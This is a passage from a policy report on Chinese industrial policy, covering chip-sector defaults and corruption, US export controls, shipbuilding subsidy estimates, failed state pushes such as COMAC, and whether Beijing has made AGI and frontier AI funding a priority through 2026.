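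Unigroup borrowed much of the money, often for a few years at a time, while a memory plant can take a decade to pay for itself. Lenders seem to have assumed that the state would rescue a company that belonged to one of China's top universities. In November 2020 Unigroup, with total debts of around 200 billion yuan, failed to repay a bond of 1.3 billion yuan. In July 2021 a creditor asked a court to begin bankruptcy proceedings, and a year later a group of largely state-backed investors took over the company for about 60 billion yuan.

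The chip businesses carried on under the new owners, and YMTC became one of the industry's biggest successes. So although Unigroup's creditors and shareholders suffered, much less of the money was wasted than at Hongxin, where almost nothing useful remained.

### The corruption cases

In July 2022, the month the takeover was completed, the Communist Party's discipline agency began a series of investigations into the people who ran the Big Fund. Its targets included Ding Wenwu, the fund's president, and Lu Jun, the former head of Sino IC Capital, which managed the fund's investments. Investigators also took away several of Lu's former colleagues.

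In May 2025 a court in Jilin gave Zhao a death sentence with a two-year reprieve, which Chinese courts normally commute to life in prison. The court found that Zhao had illegally taken state assets worth more than 470 million yuan and had caused the state to lose another 890 million yuan by steering business to friends.

The Big Fund was supposed to use professional managers to avoid the weaknesses of ordinary subsidies. But one company managed the whole first phase, and its small staff decided which chipmakers got billions of yuan. The shareholders who should have supervised it were ministries, state banks and state firms, none of which were risking their own money. Secrecy and the political importance of chips probably made outsiders reluctant to ask questions. The discipline agency acted eight years after the fund opened, when the first phase had already invested its money.

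### What export controls did

The US introduced controls on Chinese chipmaking in stages. In 2018 it barred American suppliers from dealing with Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed DRAM maker, and began pressing the Dutch government to stop ASML from selling EUV machines to China. It restricted Huawei in 2019 and SMIC in 2020, and in October 2022 it imposed much broader limits on advanced chips and the tools to make them.

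There is good evidence that the controls slowed the Chinese effort. Work at Jinhua's nearly finished plant stopped within months, despite plenty of state money. No Chinese customer has ever received an EUV machine. People involved in the Shenzhen project told Reuters that the controls had held back self-sufficiency for years and limited Huawei's output of advanced chips. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* reports that SMIC's 7nm chips depended on DUV machines it had stockpiled from ASML before the restrictions took effect. In 2022, Apple dropped a plan to buy YMTC's flash memory.

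The controls also helped Chinese toolmakers by giving them customers. AI Futures Project reports that Chinese etching, deposition and cleaning firms had unusually high sales as chipmakers looked for suppliers that the US couldn't cut off. The domestic share of tool purchases more than tripled in the three years after the 2022 controls. Engineers at these firms could now test their machines on real production lines, which had been hard when chipmakers could easily buy foreign tools.

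But the controls don't explain all of this growth. NAURA's revenue more than doubled between 2020 and 2022, mostly before the broad controls, when Chinese companies were building many new plants. The requirement to buy half of all equipment at home is Beijing's own policy, and the Big Fund was investing in toolmakers years earlier. Beijing might have pushed domestic tools even without the controls, though chipmakers would have resisted more if they could still have bought any tools they wanted.

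The two effects were strongest in different segments. In etching and deposition, Chinese firms already had usable products, so their sales rose fairly quickly when Chinese chip plants lost foreign suppliers. In lithography, they had nothing good enough to sell, even to a captive market. The help for toolmakers has done little for advanced chips so far, because a plant with Chinese etching tools still needs ASML's lithography machines.

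Neither effect has reached full strength, because the controls left large gaps. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024 and spent a record $49.5 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024. It accounted for 41 percent of ASML's system sales that year and 20 percent in 2026.

The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would close some of these gaps by banning sales of immersion machines to SMIC, YMTC, CXMT, Huawei and the contract manufacturer Hua Hong. It would also ban servicing of the machines they already own, which could do more damage than the sales ban because those machines make all of China's advanced chips. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese chipmakers are preparing for such a ban by using independent engineers and grey-market parts to keep older ASML machines running.

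## What the pushes cost, how long they took and when they worked

China now leads the world in solar panels, electric cars and ships, but it took 7 to 16 years to get there, and it is still behind in advanced chips. The table counts years from the start of each push.

| | Solar panels | Electric cars | Chips | Ships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2001 | 2009 | 2014 | 2002 |
| Mass output | 6 years | 6 years | Older chips: before 2014 | 7 years at most |
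| Competitive product | 6 years | About 14 years | Flash memory: 8 years; advanced processors: not yet | 7 years at most |
| World leadership | 11 years | 16 years | Not yet | 7 years in output, longer in technology |
| Public cost | No reliable total | $231 billion to 2023, perhaps $164 billion | $142 billion to 2023 | $91 billion, 2006–2013 |
| Main failure | Repeated gluts | Faked sales, hundreds of failed ventures | Lithography, Wuhan Hongxin | Idle and inefficient shipyards |

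The costs are only roughly comparable. *The Power of Innovation* (Kennedy, 2026) reproduces the chip figure from an industry estimate and attributes the money to the Big Fund alone. But the fund's first two phases raised only about 49 billion dollars, so most of the money must have come from elsewhere. The government never published its shipbuilding subsidies, so economists had to estimate them. Still, more money clearly didn't bring faster results, since chips cost more than ships and have taken longer.

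### How shipbuilding won the market and lost money

Around 2000, Chinese yards built less than 10 percent of the world's ships. In 2002 Premier Zhu Rongji said China hoped to become the largest shipbuilder by 2015, and the five-year plan for 2006–2010 made shipbuilding a strategic industry. Production subsidies, such as cheap steel and loans to buyers, lowered the cost of each ship. Investment subsidies, mainly low-interest loans and faster tax write-offs, helped yards expand. Entry subsidies, such as cheap coastal land and fast licensing, helped new yards open. China overtook South Korea and Japan in 2009, six years earlier than Zhu had hoped.

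Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2025), in *Industrial Policy Implementation*, modelled the industry to work out what the support cost and achieved. They had records of 266 Chinese, 108 Japanese and 46 South Korean yards, but no record of the subsidies, so they inferred them from how the yards behaved. A yard that wants to maximise profit keeps taking orders until the extra revenue from one more unit of output equals the extra cost:

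P + q × (∂P/∂q) = MC

P is the price, q is the yard's output and MC is its marginal cost, the cost of building one more unit. The middle term is negative because extra ships push the price down. The researchers calculated each yard's marginal cost from observed prices and output and an estimate of how strongly buyers respond to price. When that cost fell after 2006 by more than changes in steel prices, equipment and other factors could explain, they counted the difference as a production subsidy. They estimated the other subsidies similarly, from yards that expanded or opened when doing so would have been unprofitable at earlier costs.

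The method could count another cost advantage as a subsidy if that advantage appeared at the same time. But using Japanese and South Korean yards as a comparison group gave a similar, slightly larger estimate of the production subsidy.

By this estimate, the support totaled 624 billion yuan between 2006 and 2013, or 46 percent of the industry's revenue. Entry subsidies accounted for 431 billion yuan of that, although some of the entry support, such as faster licensing, cost the government little. The researchers then ran the model with and without the subsidies.

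| 2006–2013 | With subsidies | Without subsidies |
|---|---|---|
| China's share of the market | 42% | 29% |
| South Korea's share | 39% | 48% |
| Japan's share | 20% | 23% |
| New Chinese yards | 143 | 64 |
| Chinese yards that closed | 38 | 43 |
| Investment by Chinese yards (billion yuan) | 80 | 33 |

A country can win a market like this and still lose money. Suppose a South Korean yard can build a ship for 100 million dollars and a Chinese yard needs 110 million. If the Chinese government gives its yard 12 million, the yard can sell the ship for 100 million and earn 2 million. China gains the sale, but the government has spent 12 million to raise the yard's profits by 2 million.

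The estimated loss is of the same order. Over the long run, each 100 yuan of subsidy raised the profits of Chinese yards by only 18 yuan. The return rises to 24 yuan if it includes what Chinese shipowners saved on cheaper ships. Most of the savings went to foreign shipowners, because Chinese owners placed less than 10 percent of the world's orders. About 70 percent of China's extra output replaced ships that Japan and South Korea would have built. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) summarizes an earlier study by Kalouptsidi, which also found that subsidies had moved work from low-cost Japanese yards to higher-cost Chinese ones.

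Officials with output targets could still regard the policy as a success, because each yuan of production or investment subsidy, used alone, raised the industry's revenue by about 1.5 yuan.

Entry subsidies gave the lowest return. Used alone, they brought in 32 yuan of profit per 100 yuan spent, compared with 50 for production subsidies and 74 for investment subsidies. A yard has to build or invest to benefit from the other two, so more of that money went to efficient firms. Firms of above-median efficiency received 82 percent of production subsidies but only 49 percent of entry subsidies. Anyone who wanted to set up a shipyard could get free land, the researchers said on the American Economic Association's *Research Highlights Podcast*. Many of the new yards closed after the financial crisis, and by 2020 the number of active yards had fallen by almost half from its 2009 peak.

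The government also timed the subsidies poorly. It gave out 90 percent of the money during the boom of 2006–2008, when yards were already busy and expansion was expensive. In the model, production and investment subsidies return 38 yuan for every 100 spent in a boom and 70 in a slump, when they bring idle yards into use.

The government later restricted entry and drew up a "White List" of yards that would get priority for support. Barwick and colleagues estimate that subsidizing only the 56 most profitable yards would have returned 71 yuan per 100 yuan of subsidy, compared with 37 for subsidizing every yard. Of the 56 White List yards they could trace, only 31 were among those they had identified as most profitable, and the White List favoured state firms.

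Some of the benefits may lie outside the industry. More ships meant lower freight rates, which the researchers estimate raised China's trade by 144 billion dollars a year, while the subsidies averaged 11.3 billion. But the added trade is not all added income, since a shipment that happens only because freight is a few percent cheaper can't be worth much more than that saving. China may have gained more from cheaper freight on goods it would have traded anyway, but the researchers did not estimate that gain. Naval shipbuilding also grew several-fold at yards that build both warships and commercial ships, though there is too little data to show that the subsidies caused this.

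### The bill for the whole economy

Estimates of China's total spending on industrial policy vary almost threefold. *Red Ink* (DiPippo, Mazzocco and Kennedy, 2022) estimates that China spent at least 1.73 percent of GDP, or 248 billion dollars, in 2019, counting only the support that could be measured. On a narrower definition that allows comparison between countries, China spent 1.48 percent, South Korea 0.67 percent and the United States 0.39 percent.

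The total is deliberately low. It leaves out government purchasing and counts only 10 percent of new investment by state funds as a subsidy, because the state gets shares in return. Kennedy later changed some of the assumptions and got 4.9 percent of GDP, or about 700 billion dollars a year, The Wire China reported.

Garcia-Macia and colleagues at the IMF put the cost at 4.4 percent of GDP in 2023. Their estimate includes cash subsidies of 2.0 percent, compared with 0.38 percent in *Red Ink*, which left out unlisted private companies. The difference in subsidies explains about 60 percent of the gap between the two totals, so the figures conflict less than they seem to. A total near 4 percent is more plausible than *Red Ink*'s 1.73 percent, which was meant as a minimum.

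A subsidy moves money from taxpayers to firms, so most of this money is not lost. The economy does lose the output that workers and capital would have produced in better firms. The IMF economists put this loss at 1.2 percent of productivity, which would be about 170 billion dollars a year in an economy the size of China's in 2019. But an estimate of how well an economy uses its present resources can easily leave out later benefits, such as the cheaper batteries that came from years of production.

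Evidence from individual firms is also discouraging. Branstetter, Li and Ren, in *Picking Winners?*, compared the direct subsidies that Chinese firms received from 2007 to 2018 with the firms' productivity, meaning their output from a given amount of labour and capital. Less productive firms tended to get more money, and larger subsidies tended to be followed by slower productivity growth. Even subsidies meant for research or new equipment did not speed up that growth. Subsidized firms did employ slightly more people, so officials may have been protecting jobs.

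The researchers call their analysis largely descriptive. Weak firms might have done badly even without the subsidies, and the study doesn't cover cheap loans, land or purchasing. Its findings are therefore compatible with those of the solar study, in which city subsidies tied to production and innovation raised patenting. Grants to firms across the economy include many rescues, while the solar subsidies went to a young industry with room to improve.

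### Pushes that failed or stalled

Solar panels and electric cars are famous because they succeeded, so they are a poor sample of China's industrial pushes. Large passenger aircraft have been a priority since the 1970s. Chinese engineers built only three Y-10s, a jet modelled on the Boeing 707, and a later partnership with the American company McDonnell Douglas achieved little. In 2008 the government founded COMAC, a state-owned aircraft maker, with 19 billion yuan of assets. COMAC first delivered its regional jet to an airline in 2015, about five years late.

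COMAC's larger C919 entered service only after December 2022, and airlines had received 16 by the end of 2024, fewer than Boeing or Airbus builds in a month. Foreign suppliers provide about 90 percent of the C919's components. Kennedy writes that Chinese airlines would rather fly Boeing and Airbus planes, which use less fuel and are more reliable. COMAC has hired several hundred foreign experts, but gives them little authority and keeps them apart from their Chinese colleagues.

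China's push into petrol cars was costly and missed its aim. From the mid-1980s to the mid-2000s, the government paired large state carmakers with foreign companies and expected the state firms to learn enough to replace their partners. Instead, the state firms came to depend on their partners' technology and brands. Private companies such as Geely and BYD entered the business despite rules meant to keep them out, and later did much better with electric cars.

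Made in China 2025 is a fairer test of state pushes than a list of winners, because Beijing chose its ten sectors in advance. Assessments of the results differ. The South China Morning Post found in 2024 that China had met more than 86 percent of 260 targets. NBC Connecticut reported that the European Chamber of Commerce in China found in 2025 that China had clear technological leadership in only three of the ten sectors: shipbuilding, high-speed rail and electric cars. High-speed rail had largely reached its goals before the plan began.

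In a study for the US Chamber of Commerce, Rhodium Group judged each sector on imports, reliance on foreign firms, global competitiveness and technology. Railway and power equipment did well on all four, while high-end machine tools and aerospace did badly. Information technology, medicine and marine equipment had mixed results. Between 2015 and 2023, China's share of world exports rose from 28 to 40 percent in power equipment and from 3 to 9 percent in vehicles.

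Much of the disagreement arises because a sector can meet some targets without leading the world. Chinese suppliers have largely taken over the home market for car antennas, for example, but do not compete well abroad. Large sales also don't guarantee large profits. Rhodium Group cites research on the world's biggest companies in 2022, in which firms from mainland China and Hong Kong earned 16 percent of all profits but only 6 percent of those in high-tech industries.

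### What separates fast cases from slow ones

Kennedy found that China does best where the technology is only moderately difficult, firms can improve in small steps and large-scale production lowers costs. Rhodium Group found the largest gains in world market share in industries that needed a lot of capital, had a large home market or had no established leader. These findings and the cases above suggest five conditions for a fast push. Almost any pattern can be made to fit so few cases, so it helps to test each condition against a case that seems to contradict it.

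**Technology for sale abroad.** Access to foreign technology helps mainly when the buyer also needs to learn. Early solar firms could buy complete production lines from Germany, but they had to compete with whatever they made on them. China's medicine industry benefited from founders who had worked for Western drug companies, and China's share of the world's clinical trials rose from 25 percent in 2019 to 39 percent in 2023. State carmakers had foreign partners for twenty years and still fell short in petrol cars. They could make money by selling their partners' brands, so they had little reason to develop cars of their own.

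**A standard product that gets cheaper to make with practice.** Solar panels and batteries became much cheaper as factories made more of them. Airliner makers get far less practice because the world buys only a few thousand aircraft a year. A fatal crash could also end a new maker's prospects. Barwick and colleagues found no sign that Chinese shipyards' costs fell as they built more, yet China took the market. Subsidies can evidently win a market without this learning, but its absence helps explain why the shipbuilding subsidies returned so little.

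A cheaper push, to make ballpoint pen tips, did not end China's reliance on imports. China uses billions of ballpoint pens a year, and after the premier complained about imported tips in 2015, the government gave producers more than 20 million dollars to develop their own. A state steelmaker announced success two years later, but imports were still growing in 2023. The push fell short even though tips are a standard product needed in huge volumes, because making good ones takes precise machining and pen makers could keep buying foreign ones.

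**Large demand.** Government fleets bought many of the first electric cars, which gave makers sales before their products were good. The demand doesn't have to be at home. Solar firms grew by selling to European customers, and China's drug industry advanced although price controls kept its home market relatively small. Nor is a large home market enough, since China will probably buy about a fifth of the world's new airliners through 2040 and COMAC is still struggling. Buyers also have to accept early versions, which is easier with city taxis than with airliners.

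**Many rival firms.** Hundreds of entrants helped China find good electric carmakers, while COMAC has no serious domestic competitor. But in shipbuilding, the subsidies that brought in many new firms were the most wasteful. YMTC and CXMT made competitive memory chips without hundreds of Chinese rivals, though they had to measure themselves against Samsung and Micron. The number of firms seems to matter less than whether weak ones lose support. Barwick and colleagues point out that successful East Asian governments withdrew help from firms that performed badly, while Latin American governments had no good way to do so.

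**A push is more likely to work if foreigners can't withhold any essential input.** Advanced chips don't meet this condition because foreigners can withhold lithography machines. Huawei's telecoms business looks like an exception, since it had 35 percent of the world market for 4G and 5G base stations in 2024 despite years of US restrictions. But it was already among the largest suppliers in 2015, before the restrictions began, and without foreign parts it is easier to defend a lead than to build one.

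The C919 is a different kind of exception, because it was late even though its main Western suppliers kept selling to COMAC. Foreign supply can't make up for weak engineering or a protected state firm. Relying on foreign parts also leaves COMAC exposed. Kennedy expects production would stop immediately if the United States and Europe withheld major parts such as engines and flight electronics. China's replacement engine, the CJ-1000, is still in development, and its makers aim for commercial use by 2030, but Kennedy notes that China's aviation industry has missed every deadline it has set.

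## Has Beijing made AGI a priority?

What state capital could do for frontier AI depends partly on how much China's leaders want AGI, and their statements are ambiguous. The estimates later in this report use three levels of priority, which differ mainly in who gets the best chips and how much cost matters.

| Level | Aim | Money and chips | Labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present course | AI is one priority among several, mainly a tool for industry | The state backs many kinds of AI, and companies buy their own chips | Compete with each other |
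| Raised priority | Leading models become a national goal | The state steers money and scarce chips to the leading labs | Stay separate, with state backing |
| Crash programme | AGI comes before most other goals | The state pools compute, and cost is secondary | Work together under central direction |

Beijing can organise a crash programme, and the state-run Shenzhen project to build an EUV machine is close to one. On AGI, however, the evidence up to December 2026 suggests Beijing has not changed course, although it gives compute much more attention than it did a year earlier.

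### The case that it has

The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* makes the most detailed case that Beijing has made AGI a priority. It traces the goal to the State Council's 2017 AI plan, which listed general AI models and theory as a research subject. In 2020 the city of Beijing and two ministries backed a new institute for general AI. In 2023 the city announced measures to pool compute from several cloud providers and look for new routes to AGI. Shanghai started its own AGI programme in April 2025, the same month Xi told the Politburo to seize the lead in AI.

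On this view, Beijing's emphasis on industry is not evidence against an interest in AGI, because the two goals support each other. Applications bring in money and political support, while frontier research makes China less dependent on foreign technology.

However, much of this evidence is about AI in general. The Jamestown Foundation concedes that Xi didn't use the term AGI in his 2018 speech to the Politburo, and it describes his 2025 remarks only as a "tacit endorsement". The usual Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean general-purpose AI.

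According to the newsletter ChinaTalk, the Politburo first used the term AGI in spring 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, and the Party newspaper People's Daily soon explained that it meant AI that can do many tasks, as opposed to specialised AI. The industry ministry, MIIT, included the term in a funding round that also covered the metaverse. The projects were supposed to set up data centres with 1,024 processors by 2025, when American companies were building clusters of about 100,000.

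The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 is better evidence. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls it the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. The plan includes an instruction to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence", in the translation used in Zilan Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*. The plan's next sentence deals separately with general-purpose large models, so this time the term probably does mean AGI.

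Still, the line commits nobody to much. It comes with no sum of money, deadline or responsible ministry, and AGI doesn't appear in the plan's executive summary. This is only a signal, the first of the six stages. Its main practical effect is probably to let laboratories and cities cite the national plan when they ask for AGI funding.

Some Chinese companies are much more explicit. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said, "Our destination is AGI." In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, called AGI a certainty and said the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Wu had earlier made a commercial case for AGI, arguing that wages make up about half of the world's GDP, so a technology that could do most human work would create the world's largest industry. In July 2026 the founder of Zhipu, another leading developer, told staff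 about a new plan for AGI research, according to TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026).

These statements suggest what the companies would do with more chips, but they don't show that Beijing will provide the chips. Founders also have reasons to exaggerate. Qian notes that Zhipu's chief executive described a route to AGI in an interview just before the company's stock market listing. Liang met both Xi and Premier Li Qiang soon after DeepSeek became famous in early 2025, but the premier's annual report that spring still focused on applications.

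### The case that it hasn't

Beijing's main AI policy is "AI Plus", a State Council plan of August 2025 to spread AI through the economy. It calls for AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70 percent penetration by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, Rebecca Arcesati considers these numbers signals to officials and firms rather than real targets. Even so, they give ambitious officials a reason to put AI into factories and hospitals, and there is no comparable number for AGI.

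In *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI*, Chen Changhua (2026) calls the Five-Year Plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued", even though Chinese developers had seven of the world's 28 highest-ranked language models when the plan came out. Chen attributes the tone partly to fear of job losses, and finds that state funding favours industrial automation over advanced AI research.

The planning commission (NDRC) held the same position in November 2026. At a press conference on 3 November, NDRC official Wang Ruomeng said practical use should drive technical innovation, Yicai reported. The first priorities are mining, work at heights and disaster relief. National pilot bases will supply compute, models and data to companies in manufacturing, energy, transport and health care. Wang also promised early warning of job losses caused by AI.

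Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026) cites an NDRC figure of more than 80 percent for AI penetration in key industries. That would already exceed the 2027 target if both figures measured the same thing, but what counts as penetration is unclear.

There is also no sign of a central AGI project. In early 2025 ChinaTalk staged a debate between a believer and a sceptic on whether China was racing to AGI, and judged the sceptic's case stronger. An earlier national AI "megaproject" had spent only about $300 million across dozens of small research projects. China added perhaps a million AI chips in 2024, but they were spread across many small clusters, which the sceptic took as a sign that nobody believed in AGI enough to bring them together.

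That last point is now weaker. By July 2026 China's first cluster of 100,000 domestic AI chips was running, according to the state broadcaster CCTV. The NDRC had also discussed compute at three monthly briefings in a row, after rarely addressing it before 2026. But companies are supposed to provide most of the investment, and in June the NDRC said market forces would play the decisive role in building the national computing network. If Beijing made AGI a higher priority, the state would decide who gets the chips.

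China's purchases of foreign chips don't suggest great urgency either. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced AI chip the United States will license for sale to China. In November 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s because China was trying to build its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026). A government racing to AGI would probably want every good chip it could get. Bessent has an interest in making US policy look successful, but his explanation fits Arcesati's view that self-reliance is still Beijing's top goal in chips. Beijing seems willing to accept slower progress in AI models now to build up its own chip industry.

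The Wire China argues that analysts are wrong to read China's focus on applications as a lack of interest in frontier AI, and cites strong new models from Moonshot and Zhipu. This is a fair description of the labs. Qian adds that Chinese labs already do much of what American labs regard as the path to AGI, but without using the term. The developer MiniMax, which other Chinese companies regard as purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code. The state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute built a system that feeds its AI agents' experience back into training, and presented the work as a contribution to AI Plus.

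So some AI Plus money probably already funds AGI research, and the labs' silence about AGI is weak evidence of what they are working on. But none of this shows that the leadership has given the best labs priority for money and chips.

### Xi's speech and the talks with Washington

Xi gave the keynote speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, his first in-person appearance there. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, specialists describe a speech about using AI, sharing it with other countries and controlling it. Xi repeated China's commitment to open-source models, which would be an odd policy for a country secretly racing to build AGI. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China expects stricter testing before release and tighter rules on what Chinese developers may publish.

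Xi also spoke of "loss of control", which Arcesati believes is his first known use of the phrase about AI specifically. This could mean that he takes very powerful AI seriously, since AI that only improved manufacturing would give him little reason to worry about losing control. Arcesati is more cautious, because the Party also uses "control" to mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group thinks Beijing now talks more about safety because Chinese models are approaching the frontier and the government wants to be a credible leader abroad.

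In September 2026, during Xi's state visit to Washington, China and the United States agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. They had already held a first round of AI talks during their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

The White House calls the new talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese government's text calls them the "AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), which quotes both texts, explains that "super intelligence" is President Trump's name for AI. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that both leaders agreed to use the term, but Beijing's text does not use it. The name is therefore no evidence that China is pursuing superintelligence.

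On 10 November, Bessent said the United States and China expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

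Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. It is unclear whether the dialogue held a separate session in November, as the two governments had planned. The disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

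The agreement doesn't limit how much compute either country may build or what it may train, so it would not stop Beijing from making AGI a higher priority. It may make a panicked decision less likely if officials use the channel to correct false alarms.

### What could raise the priority

Beijing might make AGI a priority if it came to believe that AI can take over AI research. Many people at American labs expect this to produce rapid, self-reinforcing progress, so the first country to get there could pull far ahead. If Chinese leaders shared this view, they would find it dangerous to wait. Opinion can change quickly after a single impressive model. Allen Zhu, a prominent Chinese investor, had called believers in AGI delusional, but in February 2025 he said that DeepSeek was "almost" making him believe in it.

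A worse chip shortage could have the same effect. In November 2026 the US government restricted the advanced chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent compute. If the leading labs lose that compute, they will need more of China's limited domestic chip supply, and Beijing may have to choose between supplying them and supplying everyone else.

Scientists may also be influencing Beijing. Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, and Qian finds that the Five-Year Plan's wording closely follows the way Chinese AI scientists talk about AGI. But many of these scientists, including Zheng, believe that AGI has to learn by acting in the physical world. If Beijing took their advice, much of the new money might go to robots and factory data, where China is strong, rather than to larger clusters for language models. Making AGI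 a higher priority could then advance frontier AI less than American observers would expect.

### What holds Beijing back

On 25 November 2026, Study Times, the newspaper of the Central Party School, warned against a rush into compute. The article describes local state companies that bought cheap or mid-range AI chips without first finding customers, and now own centres that can't keep up with the needs of large models. If such a centre fails commercially, its owner cannot recover the cost of building, powering and maintaining it. The article warns of long-term debt pressure and even financial risk.

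A day later an editorial in Yicai, a business newspaper, blamed the usual incentives of local governments. Their companies often finance computing centres as they would toll roads, expecting a steady income, although AI chips and the demand for them change quickly. Both newspapers want the market to decide who builds what.

These are good arguments against letting every city build its own centre, but they apply less to Beijing making AGI a higher priority. According to Study Times, the big internet companies use their advanced chips at full capacity, so sending more chips to them might reduce waste. The central government could also pay for a few large clusters without adding to local debt. But officials might choose the wrong labs. In shipbuilding, their White List left out many of the most profitable yards.

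Concern for control is probably a more lasting obstacle. In 2023 Baidu had to wait months for a licence to offer its chatbot to the public, which suggests that Beijing will accept delay for the sake of stability. In *Inside China's mind on AI*, VandeHei (2026) describes officials as focused on AI that they can monitor and steer throughout the economy. A crash programme for AGI might produce something they couldn't steer. But officials could supervise one state project more easily than a dozen private labs, so fear of losing control might also lead Beijing to bring the labs together.

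### What outsiders would see first

ChinaTalk suggested looking for a radical concentration of resources together with a change in what leaders say in public. The resources are the better guide, because Chinese officials can mention AGI without funding it and labs can work on it quietly. Local AGI competitions and funds are poor evidence too, because cities produce them whenever Beijing shows an interest in a technology.

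If Beijing made AGI a higher priority, the first sign would probably be a change in who gets chips. Smaller companies might complain that they could no longer buy or rent the best ones, while a few labs suddenly trained much larger models. A rush of orders for H200s would be another sign, since it would mean Beijing had put model development ahead of self-reliance.

A retreat from open-source releases would be harder to interpret. Media reports in 2026 suggested that Beijing might restrict foreign access to Chinese models, but it could do so to prevent misuse or protect know-how. Companies might also stop giving their models away because training has become so expensive.

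In a crash programme, researchers from rival companies would start working for one organisation, and well-known researchers might stop publishing. Outsiders could miss this for some time. Reuters, for example, reported on the Shenzhen EUV prototype most of a year after engineers had completed it. Large computing clusters would be harder to hide than one machine in a laboratory, because they need big buildings and a lot of electricity.

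## State money in AI since 2023

Beijing has committed a lot of money to AI since 2023, though it may not have made AGI a priority. How fast the money moved depended largely on who was investing it. A new national fund took about 17 months to buy a small stake in DeepSeek. Four months later, state firms that already had cash put far more into DeepSeek in a single round.

### The National AI Fund

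In January 2025, days after the United States tightened its chip export controls, China's industry and finance ministries set up the National AI Industry Investment Fund. The fund has about 60 billion yuan and can invest in areas ranging from computing and data to robots and self-driving cars, according to Wang.

The third phase of the Big Fund supplied practically all of the 60 billion yuan and is the only limited partner, according to an October 2026 tally by the Chinese investment commentator Zhantou Guancha, *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计*. The 60 billion is therefore part of the 344 billion yuan that the third phase raised in 2024, and adding the two would count it twice. Using an existing fund probably helped the ministries move quickly, but it left less money for chips.

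Investing the money has taken longer. After 21 months, Zhantou Guancha could find about 16 deals, with disclosed investments totaling about 5.4 billion yuan, or 9 percent of the fund.

Official statements neither confirm nor contradict this. In August 2026, Xin Guobin, a vice minister at MIIT, said the ministry would get AI funds to invest more (Xinhua, *工信部：推动人工智能基金汇聚金融“活水”*, 2026). On 19 October, Wei Wei, another MIIT official, said the National AI Fund had already invested in a number of high-quality projects, but named no companies and gave no total (Caixin, *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家*, 2026). *去年AI核心产业规模超万亿元* (2026), Beijing News' account of the same briefing, mentions only that the ministry had set up the fund.

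The fund has invested some of the missing 91 percent in amounts that nobody has published. It has never released a list of its holdings, so outsiders rely on company announcements and the company register, which shows who owns shares but often not what they paid. The tally includes no figure for the fund's investment in Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models and raised more than $3.5 billion in the round the fund joined. If the fund supplied a fifth of that, its investment in Moonshot alone would be almost 5 billion yuan.

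Most of the 60 billion yuan fund is probably unspent. Its investments in DeepSeek and the video generator Kling AI make up about 2.4 billion yuan of the disclosed total, an average of 1.2 billion each. If all 16 deals were that large, they would total 19 billion yuan, less than a third of the fund. A very large stake in Moonshot, or money placed through other funds, would raise the total, but reaching 60 billion would take a lot of both.

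It is also unclear how much of the 60 billion the Big Fund has paid in. The China Internet Investment Fund, another national fund, started in 2017 with a planned 100 billion yuan and has received 30.1 billion. It has still invested in 100 companies, 36 of which have listed on stock exchanges. One of these, the speech-recognition company Unisound, listed seven years after the fund led a 600 million yuan investment in it.

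The National AI Fund's slow start doesn't mean it has failed. The fund has a 13-year life, and for most of its first 21 months it couldn't have bought shares in DeepSeek because DeepSeek wasn't taking outside money.

### DeepSeek's two rounds

DeepSeek grew out of Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund and raised its first outside capital in June 2026. Liang put in about 20 billion yuan of his own, according to *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). The National AI Fund, and through it the Big Fund, supplied only about 1 billion, though many people had expected the Big Fund to lead the round.

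| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount raised | About 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) | About 105.5 billion yuan (nearly $16 billion) |
| Company's value afterwards | 350 to 400 billion yuan | About 615 billion yuan |
| Largest investors | Liang, 20 billion; Tencent, 10 billion; the battery maker CATL, 5 billion | Tencent and CATL-backed funds, about 10 billion each |
| Known state money | National AI Fund, about 1 billion | China Mobile and Citic Securities, about 8 billion each; China Telecom, amount unknown |

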